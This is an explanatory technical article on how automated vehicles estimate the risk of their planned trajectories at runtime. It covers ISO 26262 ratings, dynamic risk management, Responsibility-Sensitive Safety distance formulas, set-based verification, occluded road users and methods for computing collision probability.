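# Estimating the risk of an automated system's planned behaviour and its own controllability at runtime, and validating the estimates

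## What a runtime risk estimate measures and why systems compute one

An automated system computes a runtime risk estimate while it operates, to gauge the harm its next planned movement might cause. The system may be a car, a mobile robot, a ship, an underwater vehicle or a satellite, though most of the research concerns cars. Some estimates give only the chance of a harmful event, such as a collision in the next few seconds. Others also account for how severe the injuries would be. The system updates the estimate as the traffic around it and its own condition change, and can use it to choose a speed, reject a manoeuvre or widen a safety margin.

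Risk in this sense combines probability with severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible outcome and add the products, which gives the expected harm. That sum treats many light injuries and one rare death as equal whenever the products match, so some engineers assess each level of harm separately. One possible criterion given in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in driving automation, is a separate limit on the crash rate for each severity class.

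An automated car is travelling at 50 km/h along a town street and plans to pass a parked van at constant speed. The van hides part of the pavement. The car's sensors detect nobody, but a pedestrian may step out from behind the van. The risk of the plan depends on how likely it is that somebody steps out and how fast the car would still be going when it hit them. The impact speed depends on when the sensors first detect the pedestrian and how hard the car can then brake.

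### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers rate similar quantities at design time, using terms from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles. Severity is the extent of the harm if the hazardous event happens. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard can hurt someone. Controllability is the chance that people avert the harm once the event has begun, through the "timely reactions of the persons involved". These people are usually drivers, but they can also be passengers or people outside the vehicle.

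| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: 99% or more of drivers avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable: 90% or more avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1–10% of operating time | Difficult or impossible to control: fewer than 90% avoid it |
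| 4 | – | High: over 10% of operating time | – |

The percentages are imprecise. Software engineers Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee point out in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* that the 90% figure comes from a non-binding annex, which says that 90% or more of drivers or other road users are "usually" able to avoid harm. The annex does not specify which drivers, and "usually" could mean more than half the time or more than nine times in ten. Exposure is also ambiguous, since black ice on a bridge is more common in Manitoba than in Florida. Severity is better defined because it draws on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical grading that runs up to 6. An event belongs in S3 if it carries a more than 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6.

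Engineers use the three classes, for severity, exposure and controllability, to look up an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously they must develop the part. The lookup table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough. Since one step in exposure or controllability stands for roughly a factor of ten, adding the classes amounts to multiplying probabilities on a coarse logarithmic scale. An ASIL is in effect a very rough risk estimate that engineers make once for a whole vehicle type.

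ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. The hidden pedestrian can create a hazard even when everything in the car works, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind. Analysts use the same three ratings for them.

### Worst-case ratings and their cost

Engineers assigning an ASIL cannot know on which road or at what speed a fault will appear, so they rate each hazard in many situations and keep the strictest result. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a full example in 2018 for automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts considered five hazards across 48 driving situations, which combined speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. They rated one hazard, in which the car steers too little and leaves its lane, ASIL D on a fast divided highway with a rigid obstacle beside the road and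 an inattentive driver. Grade D then applies to that hazard in every situation, including when the car is crawling along an empty street.

The same logic applies to behaviour. A designer who must fix one speed for passing parked vans does not know what conditions the car will meet, so the designer has to assume a pedestrian behind every van, a wet road and worn brakes. The finished car will then pass vans very slowly even on deserted industrial estates.

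The amount of performance lost by designing for the worst case depends on the application, and the literature mostly argues that there is a loss without measuring it. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, argues that a system which monitors its situation could continue where a worst-case design would have stopped it. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, from the robotics group RRLab, proposes that an autonomous shuttle bus act on the risk of the present situation instead of the maximum risk over all possible conditions.

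Caution also does not always make a system safer. Schneider and colleagues give the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for the distances a vehicle must keep. Engineers choose the parameters during development, and the car then applies them everywhere. Human drivers break the RSS distances quite often in ordinary traffic, so a car that always keeps them may drive too cautiously, which does not improve safety and may even reduce it.

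Fixed margins still have an advantage over computed ones, because a low estimate cannot shrink them. A car that drives closer to the van because it estimates a low risk relies on that estimate being right. If the estimate comes from a machine-learned model, engineers have no established way to assure it as they would conventional software. Schneider and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether equally effective safety measures exist for such models.

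### Controllability without a driver

Worst-case ratings become even stricter when no driver is watching. On the SAE scale of driving automation, a human supervises constantly at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request, and at Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle does not depend on a driver. NHTSA's analysts rated their five hazards at each level. They rated four of them, including a sudden loss of lane centring, ASIL B with an engaged driver, but ASIL D with an inattentive Level 2 driver and at all higher levels. The fifth hazard, a steering movement that is too large, was rated D even with an engaged driver.

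The analysts had reason not to rely on a distracted driver. They cite one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took closer to 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. For Levels 4 and 5 they adopted C3 because such vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals, and they did not assume a backup system because no regulation required one.

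A blanket C3 rating discards information, because a driverless car with duplicate brakes and steering receives the same controllability rating as one without. It also pushes components towards stricter grades, which costs money. Light injuries or rare exposure still lower the grade in the standard's table, so Hobbs and Lee go too far when they conclude in Electronic Design that every safety-related component would need ASIL D. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that brakes and other parts carried over from existing models inherit stricter requirements than their makers designed them for. People outside the vehicle can seldom make up for the missing driver, since a pedestrian who has already stepped clear of the van, for example, has little time to act.

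Several researchers have therefore applied controllability to the machine instead of the driver. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) defines it as the ability of the car's minimal-risk manoeuvre to avoid or reduce the harm. A minimal-risk manoeuvre is the emergency stop or pull-over a car makes when it can no longer drive normally.

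Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, divide controllability into transferability and predictability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving function to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards in the process. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must commit to a response.

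Shinde and colleagues grade transferability from T0, the most capable class, to T3, and they distinguish the class that the architecture is designed to achieve from the class that the evidence supports in a given scene. A car's design may earn it T1 because it can dependably pull over onto the hard shoulder. If something blocks the shoulder, the best the car can do may be to stop in its own lane, which is closer to T2. They intend the gap between the two classes as evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to release. But only a check during the drive can establish whether the shoulder is free at that moment.

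### Two abilities and three tasks

Such checks are one of two abilities that Schneider and colleagues want to build into automated systems. They say a system must be able to assess the risk of the current situation and its intended behaviour, and also its own safety-related capabilities, meaning anything that affects controllability or reduces severity. For the car approaching the van, the first assessment covers the hidden pavement and the plan to pass at 50 km/h, and the second covers the state of the brakes, the grip of the road and the range of the sensors.

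Their architecture, dynamic risk management, assigns the work to three components that run in a continuous cycle:

- Dynamic risk assessment estimates what could go wrong in the present situation and how bad it would be. Its developers have to choose which features of the scene to observe, under what assumptions to project them forward, and how to rate the projected outcome.
- Dynamic capability assessment tracks what the system can still do. It covers internal matters such as component health and available computing resources, and external ones such as the weather or the guarantees that cooperating machines offer through formal contracts.
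- Dynamic risk control takes both results and plans a response that keeps the system safe at the smallest loss of performance.

A runtime risk estimate helps the system in two ways. The system can tolerate a fault when the fault adds little risk, such as a degraded side sensor on an empty straight road. It can also act to reduce the risk. If the car slows down before the van, a possible impact is less severe and the car has more room to stop. If it takes another street, it avoids the situation.

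The two components partly overlap because uncertain perception affects both assessments, and Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers must separate them carefully. If rain blurs the camera, the capability assessment may lower its rating of the car's perception while the risk assessment raises the probability of an unseen pedestrian. The car would then brake in response to both, double-counting the rain.

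The components also differ in how far engineers can trust them. Contracts about capability reduce to simple Boolean logic, which established safety methods can handle, but risk assessment may need AI models to predict what other people will do. Schneider and colleagues therefore keep a conventionally engineered last layer of defence. With the runtime estimate in place, that layer should rarely have to intervene, but it is still needed.

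### Where the idea came from

Wardzinski described two basic strategies in *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008). One is to identify hazardous sequences of events at design time and build barriers against them. The other is for the vehicle to assess the risk of each action available to it and take the safest. For the second strategy, the vehicle must keep an up-to-date picture of its surroundings and predict how they may change.

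The design-time strategy is hard to apply because the number of states is so large. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, combined ten causes of danger, such as a sensor fault, low fuel or an inattentive driver, in a model of a single generic driving situation. The model had 7,128 reachable states and 51,984 transitions between them. Even when he kept only the direct ways into a dangerous state, 112 states remained. Gleirscher also defined a safe state quantitatively, as one whose risk lies below a set budget.

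Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that static methods would force developers to make such strict worst-case assumptions that nobody could build autonomous systems at reasonable cost. Feth (2020) argued in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation from Kaiserslautern, that part of the risk assessment has to happen in operation, because an autonomous system has to cope with situations its designers never thought of and no analysis during development can cover everything it might do.

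Early work at Fraunhofer IESE rated collisions using general measures of severity and controllability. Because these measures applied to any situation, they ignored road layout, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to one another. The institute's later SINADRA monitor takes those influences into account. Patel's 2024 Kaiserslautern dissertation, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, uses indicators that a model learns from data.

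### Three uses of an estimate

In the systems that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, a risk estimate enters at one of three points.

A risk estimate can be used to set constraints for the planner, such as a top speed beside a van or a minimum sideways clearance. The planner then searches only among trajectories that satisfy them. Errors in the estimate are a problem here because a planner that looks for the fastest permitted route will tend to find routes whose risk is underestimated.

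A risk estimate can serve as a check on a finished plan. If the planner proposes to pass the van at 50 km/h, a separate safety monitor rates that trajectory and blocks it if the risk is too high. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works this way. The planner can then be as complicated as its developers like, provided the monitor is sound and a safe alternative is ready when the monitor blocks a plan. The monitor will make the car brake unnecessarily if it overestimates risk and will let a bad plan through if it underestimates risk.

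In the third use, the system watches for conditions that make a hazard more or less likely and adjusts the settings of the planner's risk measure, rather than assessing a particular trajectory. Outside a school at the end of lessons, the car might assume that a pedestrian is more likely to appear from behind any parked vehicle, and keep stricter margins along the whole street. Schneider and colleagues suggest varying RSS distances in this way, according to the current assessments of risk and capability. The adjustment can run more slowly than the planner, but a wrong setting distorts every plan the car makes until the next correction.

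## Predicting what could happen if the plan is carried out

To estimate the risk of a plan, an automated system first predicts how the scene will develop while it carries the plan out. One input is the planned trajectory, which gives the system's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. The other is the perceived scene, which consists of the road users the sensors have detected, with their positions, speeds and types, usually placed on a map of the lanes. The prediction describes where those road users may be at each moment of the plan.

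Suppose the car approaching the parked van also detects a pedestrian walking along the visible part of the pavement, parallel to the kerb. A predictor can return one future for her, a probability for each of many futures, or the set of all places she could reach.

### One future, a distribution or a set

The simplest predictor assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. Under that assumption, the pedestrian stays on the pavement and the predicted risk of hitting her is zero. Time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing, usually uses the same assumption. Constant-velocity prediction is crude but hard to outperform. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, report that the strongest planners that reason about other road users still use it on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded drives.

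A probabilistic predictor can assign a small probability to the pedestrian turning and crossing. One current example, SMART, divides recorded traffic motion into short standard segments and learns how likely each segment is to come next, given the map and everyone's movements so far. To predict, it draws a segment for each road user, updates their positions and draws again until it has one complete future. It repeats this to produce a sample of futures, from which a later step can calculate a collision probability.

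A sample of possible futures can easily miss rare movements. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) saves computing time by drawing only from the most likely segments at each step. This preserves the common behaviours but gives every less likely movement a probability of zero, possibly including a sudden step into the road. Even without that cut-off, a future with a probability of one in a thousand will usually be missing from a sample of fifty.

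Set-based prediction computes every position that a road user could reach, given assumed limits on speed and acceleration and often the traffic rules. With a top walking speed of 2 m/s, a pedestrian can be up to 2 m away after one second and 6 m away after three. The set contains no probabilities, so a position that one pedestrian in a million would reach counts as much as one that most would reach. The set also covers only movement within the assumed limits, so a pedestrian who runs can leave it.

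Some systems combine the methods. *SanDRA* (2025), which chooses driving manoeuvres with a large language model, uses most-likely trajectories to capture interaction and uses sets to mark the positions the car must not enter.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns worst-case prediction into distance formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it at the company Mobileye from five rules of careful driving:

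- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard while the follower is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

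where

- d is the distance from the front of the follower to the rear of the car ahead, set to zero if the result is negative;
- v is the follower's speed and u the speed of the car ahead;
- ρ is the follower's response time;
- a is the follower's greatest acceleration during the response time;
- b is the braking that the follower is sure to achieve afterwards;
- B is the hardest braking of the car ahead.

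The first two terms give the distance the follower covers during the response time. The third is the follower's braking distance, and the last is that of the car ahead.

Two cars travel one behind the other at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 12.9 m and reaches 26.5 m/s before it brakes. The car ahead needs 39.1 m to stop. If the follower is guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s², it needs another 87.8 m, so the safe gap is about 62 m. At 6 m/s² it needs 58.5 m, and the safe gap is about 32 m. The assumption about the follower's brakes changes the gap by a factor of almost two.

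The follower may let the gap fall below d, but it must then accelerate by no more than a during the response time and afterwards brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. The follower can work out its response to each nearby car separately and follow the strictest, which keeps the amount of computation small. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as breaking safety down into checkable conditions from which collision avoidance follows as a theorem.

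If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, it stops in about 31 m. A follower that kept the 32 m gap hits it, because it needed about 8 m more. A larger B covers more cases but requires longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite B amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic flow impossible, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. In the example, an infinite B would increase the gap for a follower braking at 4 m/s² from 62 m to 101 m.

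### Checking a plan against every legal movement

Set-based online verification extends the worst case from one distance to a whole trajectory. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a version that works with any planner:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, normally based on the most likely movements of others.
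2. The verifier computes all the areas that each detected road user could occupy by moving legally.
3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still escape a collision.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, by braking or swerving, that avoids all those areas and ends in a state that stays safe, such as standing still in a permitted place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to that point. If it fails, the car keeps to the last verified plan, including its fail-safe ending.

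The car starts at a standstill and in every cycle either gets a new verified plan or still has the old one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. This relies on the sensors detecting obstacles as soon as they come into view and on other road users obeying the law.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, using foam dummies and simulated vehicles. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side as it headed for a dummy vehicle. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the car before it hit the dummy. The car avoided a collision in all the experiments, which shows that a real vehicle can follow fail-safe trajectories in simple, prearranged scenes.

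A test of how often the verifier would interfere in dense traffic used recordings of four drives by a human along a 17 km route near Munich, treating the driver's current input as the plan. On the drive with the most interventions, the verifier approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans, or 98.36%. Of the 101 rejections, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were unnecessary. Most of these occurred because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules and allowed, for example, an oncoming vehicle to turn across the car's path. About a quarter occurred because the optimisation software failed to find a solution that existed. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%.

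These false-alarm numbers are encouraging, but they come from a replay, so nobody observed how the traffic behind would have reacted to the braking. A human driver had also already kept most of the situations safe.

### Guarantees, caution and broken rules

Supporters of worst-case methods value a guarantee that holds whatever planner the car uses. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls this guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. In critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. Althoff told Tech Briefs that simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

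Critics answer that the sets grow quickly and block harmless plans. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, attribute this to the need for a comfortable fail-safe manoeuvre. A gentle stop takes longer, so the prediction must cover more time, and the larger sets make it harder to find a plan that passes. They choose braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 3.5 s, during which a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s can cover 7 m. At 2 m/s², both the stopping time and the pedestrian's distance double. Schneider and colleagues add that time to collision and RSS leave out what is known about how road users interact, and therefore cannot match human judgement of risk.

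The other objection is that people may break the assumed rules. Pek and Althoff say that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because others may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own guarantee also depends on lawful behaviour, although their set-based prediction can adjust to individual road users who misbehave. They count it as an advantage that, after a collision, one could show that someone else had broken a traffic rule. This helps to assign blame, but it doesn't reduce the injuries of a pedestrian who crossed illegally. A risk estimate therefore has to include how often people break the rules, even for a plan that passes the check.

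The dispute remains open partly because the evidence that the method's drawbacks are small comes from its developers and from simulated or replayed traffic. A worst-case check works well for determining whether a safe continuation exists, but it cannot be used to determine which of two approved plans is riskier.

### Road users hidden from view

A predictor that starts from detected objects makes no predictions about areas hidden from the sensors, such as the pavement behind a van. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions of driverless Waymo cars in which something blocked the view. In San Francisco, a bus hid a passenger car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a turning vehicle in April 2024. The reports record only minor injuries and assign no blame.

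One remedy is to fill the hidden area with imagined road users. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, scatter points along the hidden stretches of each lane, give each a random speed up to 12 m/s and move them forward 1.5 s at constant speed. The planner avoids places where many points end up. In simulated left turns at junctions with up to five other vehicles, this cut the collision rate by a factor of 4.8 compared with a planner that modelled only visible vehicles. The test suited the predictor because the simulated vehicles also drove at constant speed. The method uses the same density of points on a deserted lane as on a busy one, so the density indicates how dangerous a place is relative to others, but not the probability that a vehicle is there.

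Earlier observations can narrow down which road users might be hidden. If the car has watched both ends of the van for two seconds, a fast cyclist cannot still be behind it. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) therefore keeps an imagined road user only if some possible movement would have left it hidden in the previous frames.

The planner also has to use this information early enough. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crest at 14 m/s while its view ahead shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs almost 20 m to stop. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop for a stationary one beyond the crest. When they added a safety filter that checked for hidden vehicles, the car drove on for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. Their own planner looks for the best trajectory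 assuming no vehicle appears, but accepts only trajectories that leave a safe response if one does. It slowed the car early and smoothly and did not need the filter. Some of the overcautious driving attributed to worst-case bounds may come from planners that do not anticipate those bounds, though this was a single scenario on a one-lane road.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured the effect of hidden road users on a larger scale. They inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and controlled how long before the potential collision each came into view. PDM-Closed, a planner that scores candidate trajectories, hit the cyclist in 59.1% of encounters with 1 s of warning and 5.5% with 3 s. LatentDriver, a learned planner, hit the cyclist more often when it had 3 s of warning, apparently because with 1 s it had often passed before the cyclist arrived.

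They also selected encounters that a car could avoid only by acting before the road user became visible. The table gives the results for the 61 pedestrian tests. The third column gives the results when the obstruction is transparent to the planner, and the last column gives the median distance covered in 4 s with no pedestrian present.

| Planner | Collisions, pedestrian hidden | Collisions, obstruction transparent | Distance |
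|---|---|---|---|
| Basic car-following | 100.0% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Car-following, slower | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Car-following with imagined hidden hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The basic planner's 100% results from how Ma and colleagues chose the tests. More surprisingly, the planner that anticipated hidden hazards travelled less far than the one that just drove slowly, and still hit more pedestrians. In the tests with hidden vehicles, it also collided more often (16.0% against 11.1%) but travelled farther (49.3 m against 36.7 m). A planner therefore has to be selective about the hazards it anticipates for the anticipation to be worthwhile.

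Ma and colleagues examined 56 collisions that did not occur when the obstruction was made transparent. In 35 of them, the car could still have avoided the collision after the road user appeared, so poor visibility does not explain every failure. Training LatentDriver on examples of successful avoidance lowered its collision rate in such avoidable encounters by 54.8 percentage points, compared with further training on ordinary recordings alone. It also drove 12.7 m less in 8 s when no hidden road user was present.

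Another approach learns a map of risk directly instead of predicting individual trajectories. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* that, under heavy occlusion, their map represented risk more stably than explicit trajectory predictions did. A competing planner achieved a lower risk score, which they attribute to its slower driving.

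### People who react to the plan

A driver in the next lane may slow down once an automated car signals and starts to move over. A forecast made without knowing the car's plan leaves out this reaction. In dense traffic, the planner then finds no gap and waits indefinitely, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a more accurate forecast of this kind would not help, because it would still leave out how other drivers react to the plan.

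In mathematical terms, the predictor should replace p(Y | H), the probability of the others' movements Y given the scene so far H, with p(Y | X, H), where X is the car's planned trajectory. Mustafa and colleagues build this up one time step at a time:

p(Y | X, H) = p(Y₁ | X₀, Y₀, H) · p(Y₂ | X₀, X₁, Y₀, Y₁, H) · …

At each step the others respond to where the car and everyone else have been up to then.

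An invented example shows how much this can change a risk estimate. Suppose the driver yields 90% of the time when the car moves over and 10% of the time when it stays in its lane, and 80% of cars in the recorded data stayed in their lane. A forecast that ignores the plan then gives a 26% probability that the driver yields (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). That one figure can't be right for both plans. It overestimates the chance that she holds her speed if the car moves over (74% instead of 10%) and the chance that she yields if the car stays in its lane (26% instead of 10%).

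Making a separate forecast for every candidate plan takes a lot of computing. Distelzweig and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that people react to the intention behind a movement, such as an early merge, and hardly notice its exact shape. Their planner makes one forecast for each intention and then refines the trajectory, penalizing large deviations from the version used in the forecast. It achieved new best scores on nuPlan and on interPlan, another simulation benchmark, with the largest gains in interactive scenes. The method in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) likewise needs only a rough version of the future trajectory, such as a left turn inferred from a turn signal.

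Conditioning predictions on the plan can also make a car too aggressive. Mustafa and colleagues warn that such a model treats the car as the leader and other drivers as followers, so the planner relies on them to make room. The risk estimate is then too low if a driver does not yield, perhaps because she is looking at her phone. To counter this, they sample several possible reactions to each candidate plan, so that the estimate can include a driver who does not yield. They report safer and more efficient driving in simulation than with planners that predict first and plan afterwards.

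Developers usually train trajectory predictors on recordings, in which traffic never responds to the model's output. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) instead trains the model that predicts the car's own trajectory in a simulation where other road users react to it. This reduced collision rates by up to 27.0% on the nuScenes dataset and up to 79.5% in dense DeepScenario scenes, compared with conventional training. These gains come from simulation, so they depend on how realistically the simulated road users react.

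### Objects that perception missed

A pedestrian in plain view whom the sensors fail to detect is harder to account for than one hidden behind a van. The system marks the area behind the van as unseen, but treats the space in front of it as empty. It therefore computes no trajectory or reachable set for the undetected pedestrian, and a verifier can approve a plan that hits her. Missed detections can also affect hidden areas if the system uses past observations to narrow them. If the sensors missed a cyclist before he rode behind the van, the system may treat that space as empty too.

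The guarantees described above exclude this case by assumption. Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within the line of sight, and suggest that future systems could treat a margin of the visible area as hidden. This would make driving more cautious and protect against errors near the edge of the view, but it would not help with a pedestrian missed in the middle of the view.

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, count missed detections among the performance limits that can lead to a hazardous event even when no component has failed. They propose a simpler second channel that monitors the scene, makes its own plans and can take over from the main one. They want the two channels to avoid common causes of failure. If both use the same list of detected objects, neither channel's predictions will include a pedestrian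 missing from that list.

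## From predicted motion to collision probability and expected injury

A probabilistic prediction gives a spread of positions and headings for each road user at every moment of the plan. The system turns that spread into a collision probability by adding up the part of it in which the road user's outline would overlap the car's:

P = ∫_A p(x, y, θ) dx dy dθ

where

- x and y give the position of the road user's centre relative to the car's;
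- θ is the road user's heading relative to the car's;
- p is the predicted probability density;
- A is the set of all positions and headings at which the two outlines overlap.

Speed does not appear in the integral. It affects where the road user will be, but not whether two outlines overlap at a given moment.

The integral is easiest when both outlines are circles. Circles overlap whenever their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, so heading doesn't matter and A is a disc. Suppose two warehouse robots each fit inside a circle of radius 0.75 m, and at some moment of the plan they are predicted to be 4 m apart, with a standard deviation of 2 m in each direction. A common shortcut multiplies the density at the predicted separation by the area of a disc of radius 1.5 m. This gives 3.8%, while the full integral gives 4.3%. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of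 Collision Probability along a Path*, point out that the shortcut does not guarantee an upper bound. If the standard deviation grows to 10 m, the probability falls to about 1% although the robots are no safer, an effect called probability dilution.

### Samples, circles and rectangles

A car is closer to a rectangle than to a circle, so its heading matters and the integral has three dimensions. Monte Carlo sampling avoids solving the integral. The system draws many positions and headings from the prediction, checks each for overlap and uses the share that collide as the collision probability. This works for any shape and any distribution, but it is slow and the estimate varies from run to run. If the true probability is 0.001, 37% of runs with 1,000 samples contain no collision and give an estimate of zero. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is still about 30% of the true value.

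Enclosing each vehicle in a single circle takes less computation. A car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide needs a circle of radius 2.46 m, which extends almost 1.5 m beyond each side of the car. When two such cars pass in lanes whose centres are 3.5 m apart, their circles overlap even though there is 1.5 m between the cars. A planner that relied on single circles would treat ordinary oncoming traffic as likely collisions.

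In *MoCCA*, Kern and Birkner (2026) timed both approaches and two alternatives on a laptop, for cars 5 m long and 2.2 m wide. One alternative covers each vehicle with several smaller circles. The other, their own, gives each vehicle one small circle and slides it along the centreline to the point nearest the other vehicle.

| Method | Mean time per estimate | Overhang on each side of the car |
|---|---|---|
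| Monte Carlo, 10,000 samples | 13.5 ms | none |
| Single fixed circle | 0.038 ms | 1.63 m |
| Single movable circle | 0.045 ms | 0.46 m |
| Several circles | 0.601 ms | 0.28 m |

The movable circle is almost as fast to compute as the fixed one, but it leaves parts of the car uncovered and can miss a collision if the other vehicle turns. Kern and Birkner therefore add a safety distance that grows with the uncertainty in heading. The movable circle can also greatly overestimate the collision probability. For two cars side by side with a 1.1 m gap and almost no uncertainty in heading, it gave 32.5%, while sampling gave 2.3%. They recommend using several circles where accuracy matters more than speed.

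### The multi-circle method step by step

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, extend the multi-circle method from collision probability to expected severity. It works as follows:

1. Cover each vehicle with N equal, overlapping circles along its centreline. For a vehicle of length l and width w, they need a radius of r = √((l/2N)² + (w/2)²). With three circles, the 4.5 m car needs a radius of 1.25 m, and two such cars can pass in lanes 3.5 m apart without their circles touching.
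2. Lay a grid over all relative positions at which the vehicles could touch. At each position, find the headings at which each pair of circles overlaps. They usually run from φ + π − δ to φ + π + δ, where cos δ = (L² + ρ² − R²) / (2Lρ). Here ρ and φ are the distance and direction from the car's circle to the centre of the other vehicle, L is the distance from that centre to the other vehicle's circle, and R is the sum of the two radii.
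3. Cut the headings into separate intervals, so that a heading at which several pairs overlap counts only once.
4. Give each interval a severity. Each pair of circles has its own formula, for example for a front hitting a side. Where several pairs overlap, take the average.
5. Weight each severity by the probability of the position, heading and speed, and add up the results. If speed and heading follow normal distributions, exact formulas cover those two, and only the two position dimensions need numerical integration.

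If the severity is always 1, the result is the collision probability.

The geometry in the first three steps does not depend on where the other vehicle is, so the software can compute it in advance. On a laptop, this preparation took 6.5 s with three circles per vehicle. Each risk estimate then took 0.430 ms, compared with 0.422 ms for the collision probability alone. With two circles, preparation took 1.6 s and each risk estimate 0.258 ms. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this fast enough for planning in real time, but that depends on the planner. A plan with 20 time steps and ten other vehicles needs 200 estimates, which take 86 ms with three circles. A planner that compares a hundred such plans would need 8.6 s unless it ran the calculations in parallel or skipped distant vehicles.

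The method never underestimates the collision probability for a given prediction, because the circles completely cover the vehicles' rectangles and so overlap whenever the rectangles do. The result can still be too low if the predictor is too confident about where the other vehicle will be. The method can also underestimate severity, because averaging a severe pair of circles with a mild one can make the collision look less serious than it is.

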